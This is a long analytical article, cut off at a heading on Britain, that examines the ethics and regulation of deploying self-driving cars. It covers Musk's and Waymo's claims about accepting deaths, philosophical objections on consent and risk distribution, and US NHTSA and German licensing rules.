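At Tesla's AI event in 2022 (Futurism, *Hands on the Wheel*), Musk explained why he thinks companies hesitate to deploy self-driving technology. He said that once you believe adding autonomy reduces injury and death, "I think you have a moral obligation to ...", even though people will sue and blame you (Common Dreams, quoting the *Washington Post*). PJ Media's *Crashes Involving Tesla's Driverless-Assistance System Are Far More Numerous Than Originally Reported* (2023) includes his reason, which is that "the people whose lives you saved don't know that their lives were saved". He added that the injured and the representatives of the dead do know.

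In the earlier example, cars 10 percent safer than human drivers cover a tenth of American miles. The families of the 3,600 people who die on those miles can hire lawyers and talk to reporters. Nobody can identify the 400 people the cars saved, who don't know themselves that they were saved, so they cannot testify for the company or thank the official who approved the cars. A company that fears lawsuits will therefore tend to release its cars later than it would if it considered only net lives saved. A regulator whom the public blames only for the deaths it permitted will tend to approve them later too.

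In May 2018, after a Tesla hit a stopped fire truck in Utah, Musk complained on Twitter that one broken ankle was front-page news while the roughly 40,000 people who died each year in American crashes got almost no coverage. Those people were as identifiable as Brown or Huang, and reporters could have written about any of them. But news editors prefer unusual events, and a new kind of crash can also reveal a defect that every other car of the same model has. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, has another explanation for the public's double standard: most people imagine that they drive better than average, so a machine that beats the average driver seems to offer them nothing.

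It can also help a company that the people saved can't be identified. Nobody could prove that he was not among Tesla's 900,000, so only statistics can test the claim, and Tesla held most of the data. The company can also benefit financially from the lives it believes it saves, because a reputation for safety helps to sell Full Self-Driving, which cost $15,000 by early 2023.

Musk's 2022 wording also set a low bar, because it made deployment a duty once the developer *believed* the system reduced deaths. In 2024, speaking about driverless cars, he wanted conclusive data. He applied the looser test to software that customers were already using on public roads.

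### Musk as a utilitarian

Utilitarians hold that the right action is the one with the best consequences overall, counting everyone's welfare equally. *Elon Musk's Appetite for Destruction* (2023), a New York Times magazine article, traces Musk's decisions about Autopilot to a rough version of this view. In 2018 Jim Riley, whose son had died in a speeding Tesla, asked Musk to let owners set a maximum speed and other limits. Musk sent condolences but refused, because he thought too many settings would confuse most people. He described his aim as "Most good for most number of people". In 2022 he called the writings of philosopher William MacAskill "a close match for my philosophy".

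The magazine's reporter asked Peter Singer, probably the best-known living utilitarian, whether delaying autonomous cars was unethical, as Musk claimed. Singer replied that Musk had a point if his facts were right. He also went further than Musk had in 2016, saying he would prefer Autopilot even if it were exactly as deadly as human drivers, provided that data from its crashes and near misses made the next version safer. This is the r = 1 case in the previous section's formula, where early release causes no extra deaths and any speed-up saves lives. Singer compared the practice to experimental surgery, in which the first few patients may die so that later ones live, and added that surgeons need their patients' informed consent.

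Phil Koopman called Tesla's use of "untrained civilians as test drivers for an immature technology" egregious. He also disputed the factual basis for Singer's support, because owners mostly use Autopilot on highways, where crashes are rarer. Singer conceded that utilitarians had always faced the problem of people "doing the sums in ways that suit their purposes". The reporter similarly concluded that a proper utilitarian would weigh all the harms and benefits and hold back while the balance was unclear, whereas Musk treats his own certainty of a net benefit as permission to go ahead immediately.

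The argument appeals to some Tesla owners. Dave Key's car drifted into a parked police vehicle in 2018 while he was using Autopilot and looking at a hillside trail. He has since bought three more Teslas. He compared the technology to the coronavirus vaccines, which saved hundreds of thousands of lives and harmed a few people, and said "we choose the path to save the most lives". The analogy leaves out the controlled trials that vaccine makers had to complete before regulators let them vaccinate the public.

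David Alford, a software engineer in Fresno, had been reporting for about two years that his car ran a red light at a particular junction. When he drove the reporter there with a new version of the software, the car stopped at the line. The reporter thought this demonstrated Musk's hypothesis as clearly as anyone could hope. Later in the drive, the car crept fully into a lane of traffic and stopped. A Honda was about three seconds from hitting it when Alford took over and accelerated out of the way.

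Alford's experience only partly supports the learning version of the argument. Tesla fixed the fault because an attentive driver repeatedly caught it before it hurt anyone. Driving supervised that closely adds little risk. The deaths come from drivers who pay less attention, so Alford's case gives no reason to accept them in return for data.

### Cruise's advertisement and Waymo's answer

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, avoided discussing deaths its own cars might cause. In July 2023, while seeking permission to expand its paid service in San Francisco, it bought full-page newspaper advertisements, including one in the *New York Times*, with the headline "Humans are terrible drivers". They presented its driverless cars as a way to save lives.

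The headline restates the first premise of the acceptable-risk argument, which nobody disputes. It gives no evidence for the second, that replacing human drivers with Cruise's software would reduce deaths. Cruise gave readers a reason to want a better driver but did not ask whether they would tolerate a fatal mistake by its software. Less than three months later, a Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

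At the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in San Francisco on 27 October 2025, TechCrunch's transportation editor asked Waymo's co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, whether society would accept a death in a crash that a Waymo might have caused, if robotaxis had reduced road deaths overall. "I think that society will," Mawakana said, according to The Independent's *Waymo co-CEO says society will accept a death*. She added that the challenge was to make sure society held companies to a high enough safety standard.

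She also said that Waymo had to be open that "it's not perfection", and that a company that is not transparent is not doing what it must to "earn the right to make the roads safer". Futurism's *Waymo CEO Says Society Is Ready for One of Its Cars* quotes her as saying that when the company discusses the possibility of a fatal crash, "we don't say 'whether.' We say 'when.'"

Her "when" is justified because even a fleet ten times safer than American drivers were in 2025 would have about one death per billion miles.

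The Daily Dot reported that the answer angered people, many of whom found it callous. Amy Witherite, whose law firm represents crash victims, said in Witherite Law Group's *Fatalities Are Not Acceptable* (2025) that it was "deeply disturbing" for a business to frame death as acceptable in exchange for innovation. Futurism's writer called Mawakana's remarks "strikingly mask-off utilitarian discourse" but found the logic hard to dispute if the cars really are safer. Witherite was attacking a stronger claim than the one Mawakana made. Mawakana was predicting how the public would react, in answer to a question that already assumed fewer deaths overall. She did not say that the public or the victim's family ought to accept the death.

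The prediction is still convenient for Waymo, and so is the demand for transparency, because Waymo was the only developer publishing its mileage. A real case may also be harder to judge than the hypothetical one. Police said a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after another car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). People who would accept a death caused by a robotaxi might still disagree about whether the Waymo caused this one.

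### Claiming a right and asking for permission

| Statement | Main version of the argument | Kind of car | What the speaker claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musk's plan, July 2016 | Already safer, with learning and delay | Supervised | Delay for fear of publicity or lawsuits is wrong |
| Musk to reporters, October 2016 | Delay | Supervised cars, described as autonomous | Critics who deter users cost lives |
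| Tesla's post, March 2018 | Already safer | Supervised | Avoiding Autopilot has "extremely severe" consequences |
| Musk at the AI event, 2022 | Already safer, if the developer believes it | Supervised | Developers have a duty to deploy |
| Cruise's advertisement, July 2023 | Already safer, by implication | Driverless | Humans drive badly |
| Tesla's reply, December 2023 | Already safer | Supervised | Withholding the systems is wrong |
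| Musk to investors, April 2024 | Already safer, given conclusive data | Driverless | Blocking the cars would kill people |
| Mawakana, October 2025 | Already safer | Driverless | The public will accept a death if standards are high |

In 2016 Google, whose self-driving project became Waymo, was arguing that the kind of partial automation Tesla sold was more dangerous than full automation because people cannot reliably take over at a moment's notice, Fortune reported. On that view, a driverless taxi's good safety record does not justify Autopilot, and the duty to deploy that Musk claimed would not apply to it.

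If a company has a duty to deploy, anyone who slows it down is doing wrong, including a regulator who wants more evidence. But Mawakana's phrase about earning the right leaves the decision with the public. Asked whether Waymo had ever held back its expansion over safety, she said it slowed down and reset "all the time", for instance when its cars were blocking emergency vehicles.

If Waymo's safety figures are right, those pauses also lead to deaths, a possibility she did not address. The number is small at Waymo's present size. At the national death rate, giving up 100 million Waymo miles would add about one death at most. Tesla's customers drive far more miles with the company's software than Waymo's taxis do. Withdrawing Autopilot would therefore lead to many more deaths than pausing Waymo if Musk is right about its safety, as would leaving it on the road if he is wrong.

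## Ethical objections: consent, fairness and who bears the risk

Musk and Mawakana both discussed deaths as a total. A total doesn't show who dies, whether they had any say in the risk or who gained from it, and most philosophical objections to the acceptable-risk argument concern these questions. Berkey (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles, Business Ethics, and Risk Distribution in Hybrid Traffic*, finds wide agreement that automated cars will significantly reduce deaths and injuries. Philosophers mainly dispute whether that would be enough to justify releasing them.

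### Bystanders who never agreed

A passenger who books a driverless taxi accepts its risks, at least loosely. Koopman told The New York Times that most Tesla customers did not know how flawed Autopilot was, so their consent is less clear. Pedestrians who cross in front of either car have not agreed to the risk. Elaine Herzberg, for example, had no part in Uber's decision to test its software on the road where its car killed her.

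The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has built a theory of risk that takes this complaint seriously. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he notes that "risk" can mean the probability of an unwanted event or the statistically expected number of such events. The acceptable-risk argument uses the second meaning, with expected deaths added up across a whole population. Hansson instead starts with the individual, who in his view has a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk, meaning a right that holds unless something outweighs it. Others may override it only if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's own advantage.

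Defenders reply that bystanders never agreed to human drivers either. A woman walking to work passes hundreds of drivers she has never approved, some of whom may be drunk. If a lack of consent made robotaxis wrong, it would make nearly all driving wrong. According to *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving* (2016), most philosophers would see that conclusion as a reason to reject the theory behind it. Hansson does not demand everyone's consent. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (van de Poel, 2015) cites him for the point that such a rule would give every affected person a veto, however large the benefits to society.

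The reply defeats the demand for individual consent, but it does not show that people who tolerate human drivers must tolerate any other risk of the same size. Hansson's condition is a better test because it depends on whether the person at risk benefits from the arrangement. Ordinary driving roughly meets it, since most pedestrians also travel by car or bus and buy goods that arrive by road. Driverless cars easily meet it if they hit fewer pedestrians than the drivers they replace, and it would be odd to require pedestrians' consent before making their streets safer. But if the cars save lives only by protecting the people inside them, pedestrians may gain nothing. A fleet's overall death rate does not show whether pedestrians are safer, so a company that relies on the reply needs separate figures for people outside its cars.

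Van de Poel would replace individual consent with approval by a democratically legitimate body. Such a body might set a high standard. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) cites a 2018 study by Liu and colleagues, which found that cars four to five times as safe as human drivers might be tolerable, but that they would have to be a hundred times as safe to be broadly accepted.

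### Fewer deaths overall, more of them on foot

The transport researcher Noah Goodall has suggested that the public might reject a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians, even though it would save 900 lives overall. An automated car could have this effect if it was excellent at avoiding other vehicles but poor at recognising pedestrians.

Suppose human drivers in a city of a million people kill 100 people a year, 70 of them in cars and 30 on foot. A company offers automated cars that would replace all human driving, and its engineers can choose between two designs. The cautious design brakes earlier and more often for pedestrians but protects its passengers slightly less.

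| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Standard design | Cautious design |
|---|---|---|---|
| In cars | 70 | 40 | 48 |
| On foot | 30 | 36 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 76 | 78 |

The standard design saves 24 lives a year overall, but six more pedestrians die. Whether this is unfair depends on who the pedestrians are. If all the residents walk, at equal risk, and 800,000 of them also travel by car, the standard design lowers a car user's total annual risk of dying on the road from 117.5 to 86 in a million. It raises the risk for the 200,000 who never use a car from 30 to 36 in a million.

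About five of the six extra pedestrian deaths would therefore be among people who also ride in cars, and whose overall risk fell. The best reply to Goodall's example is that much of the apparent transfer only moves risk from one part of a person's day to another. This reply fails for people who never ride in cars, perhaps because they cannot afford to, since they face more risk so that others can be safer.

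According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 European Commission report recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. That rules out the standard design and permits the cautious one, under which two more people die each year. Anyone who thinks society should choose the policy with the fewest deaths must prefer the standard design. Supporters of the European rule must accept the two extra deaths, but can point out that they are among people who chose to ride and who benefit from riding.

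Experts in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) emphasised protecting vulnerable people, and one held that pedestrians and vehicle occupants should receive the same consideration. Equal consideration can support either design, since counting every life equally favours the standard one, while protecting every group equally from added risk favours the cautious one.

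Human drivers also distribute risk, but in the moment and mostly without thinking. Kauppinen, in *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, points out that developers can program principles for distributing risk into the car in advance. The choice of what to measure already favours some people over others. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) gives the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot and cuts in front. The manoeuvre may be low-risk from the automated car's side, while the people in the slower vehicle feel in danger. Most of this work concerns how a car should behave once it is on the road. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, recommends mixing consequentialist and duty-based rules for unavoidable crashes, but a developer could follow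 such rules and still release the car too early.

Koopman and Widen also describe a fleet that halves total deaths but whose victims are all children getting on or off school buses. They argue that the public would not accept it. This is a prediction about public opinion, like Mawakana's, and could be wrong. The moral objection is more secure. Such a pattern would reveal a particular defect, and a company that could fix it at reasonable cost could not excuse itself by pointing to the lives its cars saved elsewhere.

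### Killing people and failing to save them

Most people believe that killing someone is worse than failing to save someone. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient to save five others with the organs. Medical ethics similarly separates a duty not to inflict harm from a duty to do good, which includes preventing harm from other sources, and van de Poel applies this distinction to technology. A company that releases automated cars will kill some people, while one that waits fails to save others from human drivers.

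How much this matters depends on how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. If it is w times as bad, releasing the cars is justified only if they prevent more than w times as many deaths as they cause. In the earlier example, human drivers would kill 4,000 people a year on the miles that the automated cars take over, and cars that are 10 percent safer kill 3,600. If all 3,600 would have survived with human drivers, the cars prevent 4,000 deaths and cause 3,600, so releasing them is not justified if w is above 1.11. Cars that are 75 percent safer cause at most 1,000 deaths, so releasing them is justified if w is below 4.

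Someone who thinks killing is even 20 percent worse than failing to save would therefore reject the slightly safer fleet on these figures and accept the much safer one. If half of the 3,600 victims would have died anyway, the slightly safer fleet prevents 2,200 deaths and causes 1,800, which raises the limit on w only to 1.22. The distinction between killing and failing to save is thus a serious objection to RAND's Improve10 rule but a weak one to cars as safe as Waymo's appear to be.

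Defenders can also question whether the distinction between killing and failing to save applies. The surgeon uses the healthy patient's body to save the others, whereas nobody benefits from a pedestrian's death under a fleet that is already safer. The learning version of the argument comes closer to the surgeon's case, because crashes supply data for improving the software. Human drivers also kill people, so switching a journey to an automated car replaces one risk of killing someone with another. A person who takes a robotaxi home after a late shift reduces the chance that she will kill someone.

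That defence works better for the passenger than for the company, which is introducing its own danger to the streets. It works well for governments, which already permit some deaths by licensing human drivers, so an official who bans a car that is safer for everyone cannot claim to be uninvolved.

### Road testing as an experiment on the public

The complaint about consent is stronger when the developer is still finding out what its car will do. Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people haven't used it enough to judge its benefits and risks from experience, so a new bridge of a known design doesn't count. He lists automated vehicles among the technologies whose effects on society are hard to predict, and argues that introducing any such technology is an experiment on society. In 2007 a European expert group warned that citizens were taking part, without negotiation, in "experiments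 which are not called by name".

He compared three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the US Common Rule. He used them to derive 16 conditions for introducing an experimental technology. The developer should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then monitor the results, contain the harm, expand gradually and be willing to stop. The people affected should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Vulnerable people should receive extra protection, and victims of irreversible harm should receive compensation.

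A robotaxi service that starts on a few mapped streets, expands in steps and can stop its cars at short notice meets several of these conditions. Selling unfinished driving software to customers everywhere does much worse on containment and gradual expansion. Patients can leave a drug trial, but neither arrangement gives pedestrians a realistic way to withdraw, since they would have to avoid the streets where the cars drive.

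Deploying cars that are more dangerous than human drivers is the hardest to defend. In the earlier example, such a fleet caused 400 extra deaths in two years so that a safer one could arrive sooner. Koopman and Widen describe this as a transfer of risk from future road users to present ones, and call it ethically controversial. The Helsinki Declaration puts the rights and interests of research subjects above gaining knowledge. By that standard, the promise of better software later does not justify exposing today's pedestrians to cars more dangerous than the drivers they already face.

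Van de Poel's framework is stricter about procedure than about results. On benefits, he requires only that people can reasonably expect some social benefit. A developer does not have to show that benefits outweigh risks, because nobody can calculate that balance for a technology with unknown effects. He also treats his conditions as obligations that stronger reasons can override, and warns against using them as a checklist. A defender of early deployment could argue that more than 36,000 American road deaths a year are a strong enough reason to override them.

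The argument that delaying self-driving cars leads to more road deaths applies only to conditions that slow deployment. Telling residents about a test, publishing the results and compensating the injured take little time, so road deaths do not justify neglecting these steps.

### Where the vaccine analogy holds

Defenders' favourite precedent is vaccines. Dave Key compared his Tesla to the coronavirus vaccines, and Slotkin compared Waymo's record to a successful clinical trial. The analogy fits the structure of the argument. A vaccine harms a few people and saves many more, nobody can say which recipients it saved, and a government that refused to license it because of rare deaths would make a deadly mistake. Vaccines also protect unvaccinated people by slowing the spread of disease, just as safer cars protect pedestrians.

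| | Vaccine | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Main bearer of the risk | The person who receives it | Passengers and anyone nearby |
| Consent | Trial volunteers give it and can withdraw | Passengers give it, bystanders do not |
| Testing before wide use | Controlled trials in stages | Mostly the developer's own programme |
| After release | The formula usually stays the same | The software keeps changing |

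The analogy with vaccines is weakest on consent, because most of a vaccine's risk falls on the person who agrees to it. Some governments have overridden individual refusal by making vaccination compulsory for the sake of public health, but normally after the vaccines had passed their trials. That precedent gives little support to a developer whose car is still in testing.

Independent approval is easier to obtain. London and Danks (2018), in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed regulating self-driving cars as the United States regulates drugs. A developer would first use simulation and closed tracks to look for the conditions in which its car fails. The car would then drive on real roads under close monitoring, moving from easy conditions to harder ones, until the developer and the regulator agreed that it was ready. A final round would measure how reliably it drove in uncontrolled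 traffic. London and Danks thought a claim such as two million accident-free miles was of little use to a regulator without details of where and in what conditions the car had driven.

Under this proposal, a regulator would approve an "ensemble", meaning the hardware, the software and the conditions the developer designed the vehicle for. For example, a delivery truck might run between an airport and a few depots. If its developer lets it deliver to any address in the city, it becomes a different ensemble and needs a new evaluation, even though its hardware and software are the same.

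Supporters of the delay version of the argument would object that approval in stages leads to more deaths if the cars are already safer than human drivers. The number of additional deaths is small while fleets are small, but it would be larger later if the trials also delayed the much bigger fleet that follows.

Medical ethics is also relevant to the choice of benchmark. Under the Declaration of Helsinki, researchers should test a new treatment against the best proven one. For a new automated car, the equivalent would be a sober person driving a modern car with automatic braking, rather than the average driver in the average car.

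Koopman and Widen show that comparing automated cars with the average human driver can hide harm. In their hypothetical case, a fleet of automated cars has a death rate 10 percent below the human average, but all of the improvement comes from automatic braking. Switching on the automated driving makes the cars slightly more dangerous than if people drove them. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Someone killed by such a car could fairly object that society could have had the brakes without the automated driving. They also cite Goodall's estimate that, after adjustments, early users of one automation feature crashed 11 percent more often with it on than with it off.

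### Before the crash and after it

Contractualism, a moral theory most closely associated with the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, holds that an action is right only if one could justify it to each affected person individually, including any victims. Contractualists therefore deny that small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a grave harm to one. In an example from *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018), saving one person, Ann, from a fatal illness takes priority over sparing any number of people a mild headache.

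Contractualists disagree about risk because a policy that is in everyone's interest beforehand can still turn out to be disastrous for someone. In "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015), Johann Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they receive one of two vaccines. The first will save every child, but the virus will leave each of them with one paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 percent chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1 percent chance of dying, so about 1,000 children will probably die.

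Frick favours the second vaccine because, for every child, a parent who cared only about that child would choose it. Rüger illustrates this by valuing full health at 10, life with a paralysed leg at 8 and death at 0, which makes the first vaccine worth 8 to each child and the second 9.99. The doctors could truthfully tell the family of a child who died that the choice was in the child's best interest when they made it. This is the ex ante view, which judges a policy by each person's prospects before the event. The ex post view judges it by how people will end up. On this view the first vaccine is the right choice, because somebody will almost certainly die from the second vaccine's failure, and death gives grounds for a stronger complaint than a paralysed leg.

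The ex ante view clearly favours deployment if automated cars lower everyone's risk. In the city example the standard design does not, so contractualists would compare the strongest individual complaint against each policy:

- Keeping human drivers leaves each car user with 31.5 in a million more risk than under the standard design.
- The standard design leaves each person who never rides with 6 in a million more risk than under human driving.
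- The cautious design leaves each car user with 4 in a million more risk than under the standard design.

The complaint against the cautious design is the weakest, so the ex ante view favours it, even though two more people a year die under it than under the standard design. Frick's reasoning therefore supports deployment, but it doesn't support the rule that the option with the fewest total deaths is always best.

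The ex post view seems harder to reconcile with imposing any new risk. Endörfer (2025) discusses air travel in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, where falling debris will eventually injure somebody on the ground who never flies. The injured person has a stronger complaint than any one passenger who would have to give up flying, so the ex post view seems to forbid flying altogether, which most people find absurd.

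Automated cars are different, because people will die on the roads whether or not a government allows them. A pedestrian killed by an automated car has no stronger complaint than one whom a human driver kills because the government kept automated cars off the roads. The ex post view therefore gives no reason to forbid deployment. It also gives no reason to recommend it, unless the number of deaths may break the tie, and contractualists disagree about that. Robotaxi journeys that replace train journeys are closer to the air-travel case, because their benefit is convenience rather than a saved life.

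Rüger's main objection to Frick is that the ex ante view gives too much weight to ignorance. He imagines a villain holding 26 hostages in glass boxes, one of them made of weaker glass. You must let the villain shoot either at the hostage in the weak box, who will die, or at the other 25, who will be disfigured by debris. If you can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak one, and on the ex ante view you should let that person die. Rüger sees no reason why making the glass opaque should change the answer.

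The same problem could arise with a car whose software is bad at recognising people in wheelchairs. If the developer knows this, wheelchair users have a strong complaint before anyone is hurt. If it has not checked, the danger seems to be spread thinly over all pedestrians, and nobody has a strong complaint. Frick partly guards against this by allowing decision-makers to act in ignorance only when finding out would be too burdensome, so a developer that skipped an easy test could not use his defence. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* goes further and argues that only objective risk, not ignorance about who will be harmed, should weaken a complaint. On that view, wheelchair users would have a strong complaint about a fixed flaw in the software even if nobody had discovered it.

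Endörfer's own objection concerns compensation after a crash. His example is Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies but loses an arm to falling debris. Ten million people live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million risk of such an injury. An airline could promise $500,000 to anyone who is hit, or pay everyone 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Before the event, the two schemes have the same expected value, so the ex ante view cannot explain why Jeb should get more than 50 cents. Endörfer calls this callous and thinks the ex post view better explains why society should compensate Jeb.

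If driverless cars lower everyone's risk, that may justify deploying them, but it does not settle what a company owes the people its cars injure. Compensation can answer only part of the victims' complaint, because no payment can make up for a pedestrian's death.

### When human driving needs the excuse

The bystander's complaint can also apply to human drivers. Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, argue that selling driverless cars is unethical until they are safer than human drivers. Once the cars pose less risk to third parties, they argue, driving should be illegal, because anyone who drives then endangers others needlessly and is the moral equivalent of a drunk robot. They later attached the paper to a Monash University (2018) submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, which had excluded ethical questions from a consultation on automated-vehicle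 safety. They told the commission that any safety standard is an ethical matter because it has to specify an acceptable level of harm.

Sparrow and Howard start from a position close to Hansson's. People may have a right to risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who have not consented. Society tolerates the risks of driving because it needs transport, and it punishes drunk driving because that adds danger for no good reason. If a car can make the same journey more safely by itself, human driving also adds danger for no good reason. They expect the courts to reach this conclusion first, when an injured person sues a driver who switched off a safer automated system, or sues a carmaker for including a steering wheel.

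The argument does not justify releasing a dangerous car in order to improve it. It also leaves the difficult question of how safe a car must be before release. A careful driver who switched to a car only slightly safer than the average driver would take on extra risk for other people's benefit. Philosophers who emphasise duties to individuals might therefore wait until the car was safer than most drivers, or even than the best. Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers would close this gap quickly, and that governments should reason as utilitarians about public health anyway. They argue that holding the cars back until they matched the best human driver would endanger many people to protect a few.

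That reply is a reasonable defence of permitting the cars but a poor defence of banning human driving. If a sober, experienced driver is less dangerous to pedestrians than the car's software, her decision to drive does not add risk, and the comparison with drunk driving fails. The average driver's risk could justify a ban only if the law had no practical way to tell safe drivers from unsafe ones.

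Speed limiters pose another difficulty, because they would prevent many deaths, yet most governments have not required them. Sparrow and Howard answer that drivers see a limiter as a restriction and an automated car as an improvement, so the public will have less sympathy for those who refuse automation. This may be an accurate prediction of public opinion, but it does not remove the moral inconsistency. If imposing avoidable risk on pedestrians is wrong, driving without a limiter is arguably wrong already.

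Classical liberals object to a ban on human driving. They appeal to John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others, and argue that ordinary careful driving does not violate anyone's rights merely because a machine could do better. Sparrow and Howard do not expect an immediate ban, because people keep their cars for about a decade and many enjoy driving. They think governments are more likely to require new cars to drive themselves and have no manual controls. Human drivers would then share the roads with automated cars for years, which Sparrow and Howard regret, partly because drivers may learn to cut in front of cars that always give way.

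## What regulators and courts require instead

Sparrow and Howard wanted governments to judge driverless cars as they judge public-health measures, by the total harm prevented. Most legal systems instead treat a net saving of lives as a reason to allow the cars, or as one condition among several, and add rules about how the cars must behave around people.

### Unreasonable risk in the United States

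In the United States, carmakers certify that their own cars meet the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and no official approves a car before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but almost nothing about driving. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a brake pedal in cars that no human will ever drive. Such cars would still have to stop within the same distance, but the agency treats whether they brake at the right moment as a separate question, according to *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), a review by the law firm Covington. A car that never braked for pedestrians could therefore meet the standard.

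The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 applies to self-driving cars and defines safety as protection of the public against "unreasonable risk" of crashes, deaths and injuries. A company that discovers a defect creating such a risk must report it to NHTSA and repair it free of charge. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall. The agency treats automated driving software as vehicle equipment under the Act, so a mistake in how a car drives can be a defect, just as a cracked wheel can.

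Every car carries some risk, so the word "unreasonable" leaves room for judgement. But regulators and judges apply it to the defect, not to the car's overall record. In 1977 a federal appeals court considered General Motors carburettors that could leak fuel and start engine fires. Few people had been hurt, but the court held that this was a safety defect because more fires were certain to follow. It also held that Congress wanted companies to fix such faults before people were injured. It made no difference whether the cars were safer overall than others of the time.

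A car that is safer than human drivers on average can still need a recall for one faulty behaviour. Waymo's published figures show far fewer serious crashes than human drivers have. Bloomberg's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the company nevertheless recalled thousands of cars in 2026 because they had driven through construction zones at speed. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of another developer, Avride, after crashes in Texas. Covington quotes the agency's list of suspect behaviours: changing lanes, responding to vehicles ahead, and responding to stationary objects that partly block the lane. NHTSA did not need a comparison with human drivers to open either case.

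American regulators kept airbags because they saved many more people than they killed, but required safer designs once engineers could reduce the danger. By late 1997 NHTSA credited airbags with saving more than 2,000 lives and blamed them for more than 80 deaths, many of them children's. The net lives saved would have justified leaving airbags unchanged, but NHTSA let some owners fit an off switch, and in 2000 it required designs that were safer for children and small adults.

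American law comes closest to comparing averages when a company wants to sell a car that does not meet the equipment standards. Zoox, whose robotaxis have no steering wheel or pedals, applied for an exemption from those standards in September 2025. Before granting one, NHTSA generally has to find that the exemption is in the public interest and that the car would be at least as safe as one that complied. NHTSA had not decided by mid-2026. An exemption would free Zoox from particular equipment rules, but the company would still have to recall its cars for a safety defect.

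### The Standing General Order

NHTSA does not approve vehicles before sale, so it depends on crash reports afterwards. Since 2021 it has required companies to submit them under a Standing General Order. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in effect from 16 June 2025 until April 2028, covers both driver assistance and systems at Level 3 and above, including prototypes.

A company must report a crash within five days if its system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began and if the crash had one of these results:

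- someone died;
- someone went to hospital for treatment;
- any vehicle in the crash hit a vulnerable road user, a category that includes pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and people in wheelchairs;
- an airbag deployed;
- a vehicle needed towing, if the company's car had a system at Level 3 or above.

The 30-second window stops a company from leaving out crashes in which its software handed back control just before impact. The order also counts a car as involved if its braking or steering allegedly contributed to a collision between other road users. For systems at Level 3 and above, companies must also report less serious crashes every month, generally those causing more than $1,000 of damage and some causing less. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

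The 2025 amendment gave companies more time to report crashes. Previously, they had one day to report the worst crashes and five days to report less serious ones. *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes* (Walters and Watkins, 2023) describes the five-day deadline. The rules are also looser for driver assistance than for self-driving cars. If a Tesla on Autopilot hits a barrier and needs a tow truck, but no airbag deploys and nobody goes to hospital, Tesla need not report it, whereas Waymo would have to report the same crash.

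The order is better suited to finding defects than to counting lives saved, because it does not require companies to report mileage. Companies may request confidentiality for the software version, the narrative and whether the car was within its intended conditions, all of which an outsider would need to spot a recurring fault. NHTSA says that companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labeled driver assistance as full automated driving, or the reverse, and that it is working with them to correct the data.

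### Germany's positive risk balance

In June 2017 a German government commission chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former constitutional judge, published 20 ethical rules for automated driving. Under the second rule, officials may license automated systems only if the systems are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving. The commission called this a "positive balance of risks", which engineers now usually shorten to "positive risk balance". It also said that if the balance is positive, unavoidable remaining risks do not count against the cars, and that introducing the cars may even be an ethical duty.

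This sounds like the acceptable-risk argument, but the ninth rule forbids "offsetting" victims against one another in an unavoidable crash, as well as any distinction by age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. The two rules seem to conflict at first, since a positive balance seems to set the lives saved against the lives lost.

Regulators can accept that licensed cars will kill some people and still forbid programming a car to sacrifice one person for others. When an official licenses a fleet, nobody knows whom it will save or kill, and each person's risk can fall. But a car programmed to steer away from five people and into one selects a particular person to die for the others. German constitutional law is strict about such choices. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have used the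 passengers merely as a means of saving people on the ground.

The commission compared the licensing decision to compulsory vaccination, which is in each person's interest beforehand even though it harms a few. It thought that programming cars to reduce the number of victims could be acceptable if this lowered every road user's risk equally. Frick's defence of the riskier vaccine rests on the same idea. This reasoning does not cover a fleet like the standard design in the earlier city example, which reduces total deaths but raises the risk to people who never ride in its cars.

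The commission's rules are only advice, but Germany passed a binding law on driverless cars in 2021. A federal authority must approve the vehicle and a state authority must approve the area where it drives. The car must obey traffic law by itself, and its crash-avoidance system may not weigh human lives by personal characteristics.

### Britain's careful and competent driver

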